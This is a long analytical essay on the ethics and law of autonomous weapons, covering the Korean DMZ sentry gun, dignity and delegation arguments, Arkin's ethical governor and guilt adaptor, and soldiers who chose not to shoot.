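Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to classify any human in the DMZ as an enemy. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the gun then tries to identify the person through voice recognition and an access code. The engineers thus decided in advance how the gun would treat a person whose status is in doubt, and they reversed the Protocol's rule that such a person counts as a civilian.

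Velez-Green thinks this is reasonable in the DMZ, though not on a border like the one between the United States and Mexico. The zone is so heavily fortified that most North Korean refugees leave through China instead. Some civilians still try to cross it, however. StrategyPage's 2008 report mentions refugees among the people the sensors missed, and its 2026 report mentions a South Korean criminal who tried to escape arrest by crossing. Such attempts are rare, but incursions by enemy soldiers are rare too. StrategyPage dates the last two North Korean incursions to 2022, and both times the soldiers retreated when South Korean troops fired. If three soldiers and one refugee approached a gun in ten years, a quarter of its targets would be civilians, even if the zone was empty the rest of the time.

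The surrender test would not protect all of them. A refugee has no weapon to drop and may run when a loudspeaker shouts at him. A badly wounded soldier may be unable to raise his arms. Sparrow points out in *Robots and Respect* that attacking such a soldier is unlawful even if he has not tried to surrender, but that a robot may be unable to tell him from one lying in ambush. Velez-Green admits that an operator could probably switch off the gun only after it had already shot someone by mistake.

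Article 36, a British group named after the Protocol's provision on reviewing new weapons, criticized this kind of solution in a 2019 paper. If a weapon cannot recognize lawful targets, its users can clear everyone out of an area and control access to it, much as armies mark and fence minefields. The danger is that anyone found inside will then have to show that he is not a target, although the law requires the attacker to show that the person is one. An access code explicitly places this burden on the person. The paper also gives the example of medics, whom the law protects even if they are not wearing the medical emblem. If armies gave them badges that weapons could read, a medic who had lost his badge might have to prove his status to a machine.

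Article 36 also objects to sorting people by sensor data at all. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whether someone is a lawful target depends on matters such as membership of an armed group, participation in the fighting and willingness to surrender.
2. Sensors detect shapes, movements, clothing and perhaps firearms, which are poor substitutes for those matters.
3. Some substitutes, such as apparent sex and age, are traits people cannot change, so the mistakes fall heavily on particular groups, especially men of military age.
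4. Because nobody evaluates the data before the weapon fires, nobody can properly explain why it was right to attack this person.

It concludes that governments should prohibit the use of autonomous weapons against people, which the ICRC also proposes.

The second and third premises apply to human attackers too. A guard at night may see little more than an outline. Article 36's main example is "signature strikes", American drone attacks on groups of men whose behavior matched a pattern, and people approved every shot in those attacks. The charge of bias does not apply to the SGR-A1, but only because it treats men, women and children alike as enemies. Only the fourth premise concerns automation itself, and it would still hold if the criteria were perfect.

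### Asaro on delegating the decision

The philosopher Peter Asaro, a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would reject an automatic sentry gun even if it never misidentified anyone. His argument has four steps:

1. Killing a person in war is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. It is arbitrary unless a human being has made an informed and considered decision to take that life.
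3. A commander can pass this decision to a subordinate, who then shares the responsibility and whom the commander must oversee. A machine cannot be responsible for anything, so nobody can pass the decision to it.
4. An automatic weapon therefore kills illegitimately, however accurate it is.

Asaro supports the second step by comparing killing in war with a trial. The accused has a right to question the rules and how the judge applies them, and he would lose that right if a computer decided the case, even if its verdicts were more accurate. Asaro thinks the laws of war similarly require a person to weigh the lives at stake, so even a machine that identified combatants better than soldiers do should only advise them and leave the decision to them.

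The comparison with a trial is not very convincing, because an enemy soldier can lawfully be killed in his sleep without anyone having to consider whether he personally deserves it. Asaro's proposal that machines should advise is more persuasive, since it would keep most of the gain in accuracy. It would slow the response, which matters little against one man on foot but a great deal in the mass attack that worries Velez-Green.

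Human operators can also fail Asaro's standard. He says an operator who approves a stream of targets without the time or information to think may be no better than an automaton. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would fail, and so would a Korean operator who turned the key whenever the alarm sounded. So Samsung's assurance that a person has to press the button would not satisfy Asaro unless that person also made a real decision.

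A defender of the gun can accept that machines are never responsible but deny that anyone has delegated anything to one. On Schmitt and Thurnher's view of autonomous weapons, the officer who switches on the gun decides to shoot whoever meets its criteria, and he is responsible for the result. The second step remains in dispute, in particular whether a decision about everyone who may enter a zone counts as a considered decision about each of them.

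Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, opposed a ban on more practical grounds. They argued that a treaty banning autonomous weapons would be unworkable, because automation will inevitably grow through small improvements that each look acceptable, and perhaps unethical, because some of the resulting weapons will spare civilians by being more precise. They thought the view that removing the human decision is wrong in itself rested on a moral principle that people either accept or don't, and that argument can do little to settle.

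Asaro answers that no technology is inevitable, and that if a series of small steps leads somewhere unacceptable, people should look for a principle for deciding where to stop. He proposes requiring a human decision in each use of force. The sentry gun supports him because its designers could add better cameras, then automatic tracking, then automatic aiming, and it would still be clear whether a person had to approve the shot. Anderson and Waxman's point about gradual change is stronger where a person still approves the attack but contributes less and less to the decision, as the officers using Lavender reportedly did. It would be hard to write a treaty that ensured the operator thought about each attack, even if it required a key and a button.

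### Whether it violates the dignity of the person killed

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, appealed to human dignity in a 2013 report and developed the argument in later statements. He held that a decision to take a life must be reasonable and that a human must make it, because machines cannot reason as people do. In his view, a weapon programmed in advance cannot consider whether there is a way to avoid killing, so its targets become "zeros and ones". He concluded that a machine's decision to kill is inherently arbitrary and treats a person as an object.

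He accepted that dignity must sometimes outweigh even the right to life. Putting dignity first could lead to more wrongful deaths. If, over many years, human guards would wrongly kill five people at the border and an automatic gun only two, anyone who kept the guards for the sake of dignity would have to justify that choice to three more families. The victims themselves probably would not have preferred it.

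In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, a doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, Saxon (2016) rejects the claim that the weapon wrongs the person it kills. Soldiers have always killed enemies without giving them a reason, and the law does not require one. Civilians who die in a proportionate attack seldom learn why the attacker thought their deaths acceptable. Saxon thinks dignity depends on how and why a person is treated, whether by a human or a machine.

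He also points out that international courts generally separate killing from degrading treatment. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder is not in itself an "outrage upon personal dignity", an offense that covers acts such as humiliating prisoners. The ruling is good evidence of how courts classify crimes but weak evidence about morality, because a court can make this distinction without implying that murder respects its victim. Saxon notes that German constitutional law connects killing and degrading treatment much more closely.

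His point about reasons is better, but it shows only that an attacker need not explain himself to his victim. Heyns could still insist that, when the attacker fires, he must have a reason that applies to the victim's situation. A human guard who shoots a man crawling towards his post at night has such a reason even if he never states it. When an automatic gun shoots, the only human reason may be one that an engineer had years earlier for shooting intruders in general.

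### Whether it wrongs the living

Saxon nevertheless thinks that autonomous weapons violate the dignity of the people who stop making the decisions. He argues that reasoning about difficult questions of value is a large part of being human, and that people develop good judgment by using it and reflecting on the results. An army that hands decisions about killing to machines deprives its members of this reasoning, and over time they become less able to make such decisions. The machines also act too fast for people to notice bad reasoning and intervene. Saxon objects to machines that apply complex and conflicting values to decisions about life and death, but not to autopilots, which follow mechanical rules about matters such as altitude.

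There is some evidence for the loss of skill, such as the Patriot crews' weakened ability to track aircraft, although better training might have prevented that. It is harder to accept that the loss violates soldiers' dignity seriously enough to decide the matter. Saxon concedes that leaving the decision to soldiers may lead to more deaths, and that machines could spare soldiers terrible memories. A conscript who is relieved that he does not have to shoot anyone is unlikely to think that using the gun violates his dignity. Saxon answers that responsibility often causes anxiety and that people should bear it anyway, but this seems less convincing for a 20-year-old on guard duty than for a general.

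The sentry gun also fits his argument imperfectly because its rule is simple. Treating everyone in the zone as an enemy is a serious value judgment, but people made it when they wrote the rule, and the gun only has to detect a human. Judgment has moved from many guards to a few engineers and officials. If that is wrong, it is more like the wrong of concentrating power than the wrong of giving up human reason. But the guards lose the chance to refuse to fire, out of mercy or because they see that the rule makes no sense in a particular case.

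### Sparrow on respect

Sparrow begins by conceding that robots might reliably tell lawful from unlawful targets, perhaps better than people, when attacking ships, tanks, artillery or aircraft within a defined area. He thinks they are unlikely to do so in cities for the foreseeable future, and even when attacking military equipment they would have difficulty recognizing enemies who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. He also doubts that outperforming soldiers is enough, because an army that carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by saying that others kill three.

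Sparrow's main objection develops Thomas Nagel's idea, discussed by Simpson and Müller, that violence must be directed at a person as a person. If the robot chooses whom to kill, no human has any relation to the victim, and in a sense nobody has decided that he should die. But Sparrow does not rely on this argument. He says that as long as the robot is not a moral agent, it makes more sense to see it as a tool, and then the relation is between the victim and the officer who launched it. That officer does not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates.

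Sparrow therefore turns to convention, arguing that what counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings. For example, mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt for the dead person's humanity. Surveys show that most people are hostile to robots that are allowed to kill. Sparrow takes this as evidence that using them expresses a similar contempt, and he thinks this is enough to justify a ban, although he admits that the case is weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

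The analogy with corpses is good because it shows how a practice can be wrong even if it makes nobody's death more painful. But the surveys may not show that people find the method itself disrespectful, as Sparrow needs them to. People may oppose killer robots simply because they expect them to malfunction or kill civilians, and that worry would disappear if the robots proved accurate. To rule this out, a survey would have to ask about a gun that made no more mistakes than a guard. If attitudes softened as the guns became familiar, as Simpson and Müller expect, Sparrow's objection would weaken too. He could still hold that soldiers must show respect for their enemies, but an automatic gun might no longer violate that duty.

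### Mines, artillery and missiles fired beyond sight

Asaro, Heyns and Sparrow all have to explain what is special about autonomous weapons, because armies have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. Artillery crews fire at map references, and pilots launch missiles at aircraft they cannot see. Saxon quotes the journalist Frances FitzGerald on Vietnamese villagers under American bombing, who could neither see the pilot nor understand his intentions. If these attacks can be legitimate, legitimate killing does not require the attacker to think about the particular person who dies.

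Someone could accept the condition and condemn artillery and missiles too. Sparrow remarks that the comparison may make people more uncomfortable with familiar weapons rather than less uncomfortable with new ones. But a condition that ruled out artillery would rule out most modern warfare, and Nagel meant his principle to guide the conduct of war, not to forbid it. Anyone who thinks some wars are justified therefore has a strong reason to give up the condition, and the dignity and delegation arguments fail in their most demanding form.

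It does not defeat a more modest version, which requires a person to judge the situation in which the killing takes place. Artillery crews normally meet this requirement. An officer decides to shell a wood now because somebody reported enemy soldiers there this morning. He doesn't know the soldiers' names, but he has a current reason to think that they are there and that killing them will help. If a white flag goes up or refugees arrive, somebody can stop the firing. A cruise missile's long flight weakens the connection between the officer's judgment and the situation at impact, but he has still chosen a particular place to hit for a particular reason.

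A landmine fails the modest requirement. The soldier who lays it decides to kill or maim whoever steps on it, next week or in ten years, without knowing what the situation will be. The sentry gun on automatic fire is similar but less extreme, because it can give a warning and accept a surrender, and an operator can turn it off. Anyone who objects to the gun for lack of human consideration must therefore object even more to mining the DMZ. Most countries have joined a 1997 treaty that bans mines designed to be set off by people, although neither Korea has. This gives the requirement only limited support, because the campaign for the treaty relied mainly on the harm that mines keep doing to civilians after a war, and much less on the idea that mines violate soldiers' dignity.

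The modest requirement also explains why automatic fire seems much worse in some situations than in others. On a quiet night, one figure walking towards the fence could be a commando, a deserter or a refugee, and an operator has minutes to look at the video and talk to him. Letting the gun decide would bring almost no benefit and could kill an innocent person. During an invasion, a person can see that an attack is under way and switch the guns to automatic fire. He would not consider each attacker, but neither would a soldier firing a machine gun at an advancing line. His decision would be about as informed as a commander's decision to order artillery fire, provided that he watched for surrenders and turned automatic fire off when the attack stopped.

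## Arkin's ethical governor and its simulated guilt

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed software that would check each attack against many rules, unlike the Korean sentry gun, which treats everyone in the zone as an enemy. He and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology finished a prototype in 2009 with money from the US Army Research Office.

Arkin called the software an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that plans a robot's attacks and the weapons themselves. When the planner proposes to fire, the governor can let the attack go ahead, change it or block it. If it blocks the attack, it shows the operator which rule was responsible, and the planner can try something else.

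### How the governor checks an attack

As Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), the rules are constraints, each with a plain-language description and a logical formula. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations, which require the robot to attack certain targets, come only from the rules of engagement. One prohibition protects cultural property such as religious buildings. Its formula is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", so it applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark.

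Before the robot can fire, an attack has to meet five conditions:

1. A person has authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need to attack.
2. The robot is certain enough of the target's identity. People set this doubt threshold before the mission.
3. No prohibition applies. A single one blocks the attack.
4. At least one obligation applies, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".
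5. The governor can find a weapon and firing position whose expected harm is acceptable for that target.

If the robot is too uncertain about a target, it can try to get a better look. If an enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.

The governor allows an attack only if the robot has an obligation to attack. This is stricter than the law, which permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them. However, once somebody has written that the robot must attack enemy convoys, the robot fires at every convoy that passes the other checks.

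Arkin and colleagues think fairly simple logic is enough, because the law and the rules of engagement state relatively clearly what they require and forbid. Some rules are clearer than others. Programmers can mark a hospital on a map, but somebody still has to decide what distance from a monument is acceptable.

### The choice of weapon and the value of the target

For the fifth condition, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release positions. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, for example because the blast would damage a hospital, and keeps the one that would do the least harm. If that harm is still too great for the target, it tries the next weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the robot doesn't fire.

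How much harm is too much depends on the target's "military necessity", a number from 1 to 5 for how important its destruction is to the mission. People set this number, and the governor looks up the harm it allows:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | low |
| 3 or 4 | medium |
| 5 | high |

The governor therefore balances civilian harm against military gain, but only by using a table that people have filled in. It works much like the limit that Schmitt and Thurnher proposed for attacking tanks, but with several settings instead of one. People have to decide how important the target is and how many deaths count as "low". They also have to decide whether any amount of harm is too great for even a 5 to justify, because the prototype's table has no category above "high".

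The order of the search contains another value judgment. In the prototype's hypothetical figures, a 500-pound bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance but could hurt civilians only within 20 feet. The simulated drone carried four Hellfires. If each had an independent 20 percent chance, firing all four would have a 59 percent chance of destroying the convoy (1 − 0.8⁴).

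A commander might prefer missiles with a 59 percent chance of success and almost no risk to civilians to a bomb with a 90 percent chance of success that would kill several civilians. But the governor checks the bomb first and stops at the first acceptable option, so it would never get to the missiles if the bomb's harm was within the limit. This fits poorly with the duty to choose weapons that minimize civilian harm. Programmers could reverse the order, but then the robot might waste its attacks on weapons that usually fail. Someone has to decide how much chance of success to give up for the safety of civilians.

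### What the simulations tested

Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulator called MissionLab. In one test, loosely modeled on a real event, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The researchers had set the planning software to attack any enemy it identified, so that there would be an attack for the governor to stop. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property.

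In another test, the drone detected an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. An obligation required an attack, and no prohibition ruled one out altogether. The governor calculated a position for dropping a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The military necessity of attacking the convoy allowed limited civilian harm, so the attack went ahead.

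These tests show that the program could apply its rules to facts the simulation supplied, but not that a robot could establish those facts in a real war. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will be able to identify targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty, which they admit existing technology could not do in most situations. They also made up the weapons data and the limits on harm. Neither test compared the program with soldiers facing the same situations, so the tests provide little evidence for Arkin's hypothesis that robots could be more humane.

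The funeral test also shows how much the governor's decisions depend on which rules people think of. The governor blocked the attack because the mourners were in a cemetery. Had the funeral been in an open field, the rule against attacking cemeteries would not have applied, and the governor could have approved an attack on soldiers carrying a coffin. The law might allow this, since soldiers at a funeral are still combatants, but many people would want the robot to take the funeral into account.

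Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design. He said researchers hand in a project and get little or no feedback.

### A guilt value that switches off weapons

The governor checks attacks before they happen. Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam added an "ethical adaptor" to respond when an attack does more harm than expected. After each attack, the robot uses its sensors and reports from people to estimate the harm done, and compares this with the governor's earlier estimate. If the new estimate is higher by more than a set margin, the robot increases a number representing guilt. Criticism from operators can also increase this number.

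In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin explains that psychologists regard guilt as an emotion that can lead people to change their behavior constructively. He adapted a formula that the psychologists Smits and De Boeck had developed for the probability that a person will feel guilty in a given situation. In the robot, it gives an amount of guilt:

added guilt = a × (w₁F + w₂C + w₃E + w₄D + τ − θ)

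F and C are the numbers of friendly and noncombatant casualties. E and D measure how far noncombatant casualties and damage to civilian buildings exceeded what the target's military necessity allowed. The four w terms are weights, and τ is input from operators. People set the guilt threshold θ for each robot. The factor a is between 0 and 1, and is lower for more important missions.

Arkin and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter that drops a guided bomb, expecting no civilian harm. Ground forces then find that it has killed two noncombatants, and the robot detects that a civilian building is badly damaged. The excess casualties and excess damage each count as one step above the estimate. The weights are 1 for each noncombatant casualty, 50 for the excess casualties and 25 for the excess damage, and a is 0.75. Leaving τ and θ at zero, the calculation is:

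0.75 × (0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The robot's weapons are divided into classes by destructiveness, each with its own guilt threshold. Suppose the bombs switch off at 40, the missiles at 70 and the machine gun at 100. After this attack the robot would lose its bombs but keep its other weapons. If it then did the same harm with a missile, the total would be 115.5 and it could no longer fire any weapon. The guilt value cannot fall during a mission, so the robot could only do jobs such as reconnaissance until people had reviewed what happened or an operator had overridden the restriction and accepted responsibility.

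This is a sensible safety device, but the guilt value mostly measures how far the harm exceeded the governor's estimate. The two deaths added only 1.5 points, while the excess added 56.25. If the governor had predicted both deaths and the damage, and the target had been important enough to allow them, the guilt value would not have risen. Arkin and colleagues intend this, because they think guilt should result only from unintended effects. But a soldier may well feel guilty about killing civilians whose deaths he foresaw and thought justified.

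The factor a also makes the robot slower to stop on important missions. If a were 0.25, each such attack would add 19.25 points, and the robot could kill ten civilians in five attacks before a sixth took it past 100. People usually justify tolerating more harm on an important mission by pointing to the greater gain. That is a reason to accept harm they expected, but much less clearly a reason to tolerate repeated mistakes.

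Switching off bombs helps if the blast was larger than expected, but not if the robot mistook farmers for soldiers, because the guilt value doesn't correct that error and the robot could repeat it with its machine gun. The adaptor also depends on someone discovering the harm, as soldiers on the ground did in the example when they found the two bodies. If an army seldom looked for civilian casualties after its air strikes, its robots' guilt values would stay very low.

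Arkin also surveyed opinion on military robots for the project and reported the results in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009). Of those who answered, 49 percent thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot and 59 percent thought sympathy would be, while 75 percent opposed anger. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man with a positive attitude towards robots, so the figures are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

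Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptor has no direct equivalent of sympathy or compassion, but contend that a robot shows compassion by strictly obeying the law of war, because the law already protects civilians and the wounded. This stretches the meaning of compassion, which can also lead a soldier to spare someone the law would let him kill. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (2019) describes a later project in which Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner gave simulated emotions a larger role, helping robots reconcile ethical frameworks that recommend different actions.

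### Weights that a system works out for itself

People chose every number in Arkin's prototype, some arbitrarily. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) explore whether software could work out the relative importance of two values itself. They imagine a commander who uses simulations to compare a very large number of possible actions. People would design the measures beforehand and choose among a few options at the end, but they could not make every ethical decision in between. The software would therefore need weights for combining measures such as proportionality and force protection, which approximates the military advantage of attacking.

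They started from the premise that a measure is more informative if its scores vary more in some situations than in others. To test this, they compared two scenarios in which an army might use an autonomous weapon. Protecting the force was more prominent in Scenario 1, while Scenario 2 was more ethically complex. They used 1,200 randomly generated scores in place of a real simulation.

The simplest of their three methods calculates weights from the variance of the scores, a measure of how spread out they are. For force protection, the variance was 7.0 in Scenario 1 and 2.5 in Scenario 2, so Scenario 1 had 74 percent of the total. For proportionality, the variances were 1.0 and 4.0, so Scenario 1 had 20 percent. The software then calculates the entropy of each pair of shares, −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂), which is 0.576 for force protection and 0.500 for proportionality. Dividing each entropy by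 the sum of the two gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46.

The second method compares the shares with an expert's prior beliefs, and gives more weight to the measure that departs further from them. The third compares each measure's entropy with that of the other measures. The average scores were 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality in Scenario 1, and 8 and 10 in Scenario 2. Applying the weights to those averages shows which scenario suits the weapon better:

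| Method | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Preferred scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Comparison with an expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 2 |
| Comparison between measures | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Scenario 2 ranks higher whenever the weight of force protection is below about 0.46, so the result depends on the choice of method. Akay and colleagues conclude that this shows the importance of including human judgment, but the expert's figures affect the weights in an odd way. Proportionality gets 93 percent of the weight because the expert's figures for it were further from the simulation's. If those figures had matched the simulation's exactly, proportionality would get no weight, so an expert could give civilian lives more weight by estimating them inaccurately.

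The entropy method has a worse problem. Akay and colleagues write that a measure should not get a high weight if its variance is similar for every option, but the formula gives such a measure a high weight, because entropy is highest when the options have equal shares of the variance. Suppose a weapon is choosing between firing and holding fire. Holding fire never kills a civilian, so all the variance in the harm score comes from firing. The entropy is then zero, and so is the weight of civilian harm. If the force protection score varies for both options, it gets all the weight.

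When there are only two measures, the third method always gives them equal weights, because the calculation for each is the sum of both entropies minus one.

Better formulas could fix these faults, but using them would still require a reason to treat variation as a sign of moral importance. Akay and colleagues suggest that if casualties are high in every scenario, they contribute less to the decision and should count for less. This is reasonable when choosing between attacks that would all kill the same number of people, but it doesn't justify giving the deaths less weight when deciding whether to attack at all.

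Akay and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that their weights differ from a person's judgment of importance, and they assume that a decision-maker has approved the measures and scaled them to reflect how much each one matters. But if the measures are scaled that way, a point of force protection already matters as much as a point of proportionality, so the weights should be equal and the software isn't needed to calculate them. If the scales don't reflect importance, the software can't calculate it from the variance of the scores.

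The method is easier to defend as a way of directing tests towards interesting cases, because a commander still makes the final choice. Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous system could derive the weights itself and then decide whether to fire. Nobody would then have decided how much a civilian's life counted against the safety of the force.

### Whether moral judgment can be written as rules

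Programmers who noticed the problem with the funeral in a field could add a rule about funerals, and then one about weddings, but the list might never be complete. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued more generally that moral judgment is not codifiable, meaning that no list of rules can capture it completely. They held that it requires abilities such as seeing that a fact matters morally, imagining situations, and revising principles and particular judgments in light of each other. They thought that robots could not have these abilities even in principle, and concluded that it was wrong to deploy autonomous weapons with the aim of replicating human moral judgment.

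The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh provides a reply, although he doesn't mention them, in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016). He thinks a large part of moral life is trying to "discipline ourselves to rules". People do this badly because they are biased, tired or weak-willed, but programmers can write rules at leisure and have others check them. He thinks perceptual skills, such as recognizing that someone is in pain, are the hardest things to automate, and the reasoning is comparatively easy. Arkin's simulations fit this view fairly well, since the logic worked but the researchers had to assume the perception.

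But obeying rules is different from knowing when a rule doesn't fit. MacIntosh himself says that understanding the law includes knowing that people should sometimes break it, and he doubts that another law always identifies those occasions. He thereby concedes much of what Purves, Jenkins and Strawser need for their argument.

MacIntosh argues more convincingly that a robot needs only enough moral competence for its own task, just as a detective doesn't need to know how to select a jury. This seems right for a weapon that shoots down missiles over the open sea, where a few rules cover nearly everything that might happen. But the programmers of a robot hunting convoys in a town would have to anticipate far more, including funerals, taxis and school buses.

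He also argues that the rules can be cruder than people expect. He imagines a machine that sentences criminals using a human interviewer's rating of their remorse from 1 to 10. Because the law leaves judges a lot of latitude, he thinks the results might be good enough. Arkin's necessity scale could be defended the same way, since the law also leaves commanders a broad margin of judgment. But even when the law accepts several answers, a simple rule may not always produce one of them. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* describes a program that assesses which of two courses of action is more evil, and identifies a trade-off between simplifying the inputs and getting reliable outputs. That trade-off is a concern for Arkin's scale because a necessity score from 1 to 5 is a very simple input.

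Whether moral judgment can be reduced to rules matters less if nobody has to write the rules. MacIntosh suggests that a machine could learn by copying people's moral reactions, even if those people cannot explain how they reach them. A neural network trained on examples performs arithmetic, but it contains no list of moral rules that somebody wrote, so it could work even if a complete list were impossible to write. Researchers have since trained models to match human judges. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can still insist that moral judgment requires imagination or experience, but then they need to show that a machine without these would give different answers, which experiments could at least partly test.

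Learned judgment is harder to inspect, however. Arkin's governor can report that it blocked an attack because of a cemetery, and a military lawyer can read the rule before the war and object that it doesn't cover funerals held elsewhere. With a neural network, the lawyer would have to rely mostly on tests, and might not think to test a funeral in a field.

### Whether a machine can act for the right reasons

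Purves, Jenkins and Strawser separately argue that even if a machine always reached the right answer, its decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect, because it would not make them for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, but who obeys every rule about whom he may attack. They also imagine a soldier who is unmoved by the harm he does. Many people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if everything he did there was lawful. A robot resembles the unmoved soldier because, in the view of Purves and his coauthors, it cannot recognize anything as a reason or care about it.

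The examples are less convincing than they first appear. People may distrust these soldiers because they expect bad behavior once nobody is watching, and that expectation is hard to set aside even when the example rules it out. A robot that had passed extensive tests might still malfunction, but it would not be hiding a wish to kill. A decision that is deficient in one respect can also be better overall. If the robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, someone who still preferred the soldiers would have to explain why the soldiers' reasons were worth the additional deaths.

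A defender of Arkin's governor can also say that the relevant reasons belong to people. The robot spares a hospital because programmers wrote a rule to protect patients, and they wrote it because patients matter. This defense works when the people who wrote a rule had in mind the kind of situation that arises. It works less well for the funeral, where the rule protected cultural property and the mourners benefited by accident. It fails for the weights that Akay and colleagues derive from variance, because nobody had a reason to think that force protection deserved 54 percent. The right-reasons argument is therefore much stronger against a system that sets its own values than against one that applies values people chose.

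MacIntosh accepts part of the argument. He says people should let a machine choose its own behavior only when it can do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the situations where they expect it to operate. He thinks it may not need feelings to do this, because a disposition to avoid goals that would frustrate other people's goals might have the same effect as being moved by their suffering. But he concludes that a full moral agent has to care about something, and that a machine without feelings has no stake of its own in what happens.

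Arkin takes a similar view of guilt. He and his colleagues say that the robot does not feel guilty, and that the word refers only to a number that changes its behavior. If only the function of guilt matters, this is no objection to the adaptor. But guilt does more in people than the adaptor does in a robot, where it only takes weapons away. Guilt can make a soldier reconsider why he acted, try to make amends and question his next order, and Smits and De Boeck's model includes the motivation to make amends. *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* argues that fully autonomous moral agents would need a motivational component, and uses Arkin's design as an example of a system that falls short of full autonomy. So even someone who thinks only function matters could deny that the adaptor has the function of guilt, while agreeing that it makes a weapon safer.

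MacIntosh adds that the importance of feeling depends on the task. A nurse caring for the dying has to feel compassion to do the job well, and a judge may have to feel something when passing sentence, as part of expressing the community's disapproval. But he suggests that if a killing is necessary, it might be better for the killer to do it coldly and without guilt. This would spare soldiers a great deal of suffering, but it is hard to see why a judge might have to feel something when sending a man to prison if a soldier need not feel anything when killing one.

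## The Afghan girl whom soldiers chose not to shoot

Feeling could still matter when it leads a soldier not to kill at all, even if MacIntosh is right that a necessary killing is better done coldly. Critics of autonomous weapons often point to soldiers who held fire when they could legally have shot, and doubt that a machine would do the same.

Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who later led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In *Army of None* (2018), he describes how his sniper team climbed a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan in the spring of 2004 to look for routes used by Taliban fighters. At daybreak, a farmer spotted the team, poorly hidden behind a rock outcropping. Then a girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the soldiers, glancing at them often. They heard chirping and thought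 she was whistling to her goats, but later realized that it was a radio and that she was reporting their position to the Taliban.

The girl left, and Taliban fighters soon came up the mountainside. The team saw them first and killed some, and the rest ran. But the gunfire brought out the whole village, and the soldiers had to call for help to get away.

Afterwards the soldiers discussed what they would do next time, and nobody suggested shooting the girl. In a talk transcribed as Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Scharre said they had considered seizing any civilian who came across them and searching for a radio, to know how much time they had.

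### What the law allowed

Scharre points out that the law of war sets no minimum age for a lawful target. Whether someone can be targeted depends on what they are doing, and the girl was taking part in the fighting by scouting for the enemy. He thinks killing her would have been lawful but wrong, because she didn't know any better and somebody had pressed her into it.

His reading of the law is plausible, since reporting the position of troops to fighters who are about to attack them probably counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. But the soldiers did not know for certain that she was doing this until later, so the rule that doubtful cases count as civilian might have protected her while she was circling them. The discussion afterwards is better evidence of the soldiers' values, because by then they knew about the radio and still did not consider shooting her.

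A machine might have had less doubt, because a weapon with a radio receiver could have detected the girl's transmission immediately and correctly classified her as a spotter. Better sensors usually protect civilians, but here they would have removed the doubt that was her main legal protection.

The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, so Scharre overstated the case when he said in his talk that a machine programmed to comply with those laws would have killed the girl. Arkin's governor, for instance, would have held fire unless someone had written an obligation to attack enemy spotters. Scharre's book is more careful and describes a robot programmed "to kill lawful enemy combatants". An army that built a weapon to guard a mountain post might well give it such an obligation, since spotters are dangerous, and the people drafting it might not consider that a spotter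 could be five years old.

### Soldiers who spared an enemy

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer collected cases of soldiers who declined to shoot an enemy they had caught unawares, such as a man taking a bath, smoking a cigarette or holding up his trousers. These men were lawful targets, but the soldiers watching them suddenly saw a person instead of an enemy.

In one of these incidents, at Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring day so much that he had not noticed he was exposed. They argued about whether to kill him and decided to scare him away. Their sergeant thought they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

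In another of Walzer's cases, a sniper saw an enemy soldier bathing and could not bring himself to fire. He handed the rifle to a comrade, who killed the man, and walked away so he would not have to watch.

Scharre also recounts a story from an American colonel. In Baghdad, the colonel's soldiers ran into a much smaller group of insurgents who had no cover. The insurgents threw down their weapons and fled without surrendering, and the Americans let them go. The colonel was furious because he expected the same men to come back and kill other Americans. He said an autonomous weapon would have fired, which he considered an advantage.

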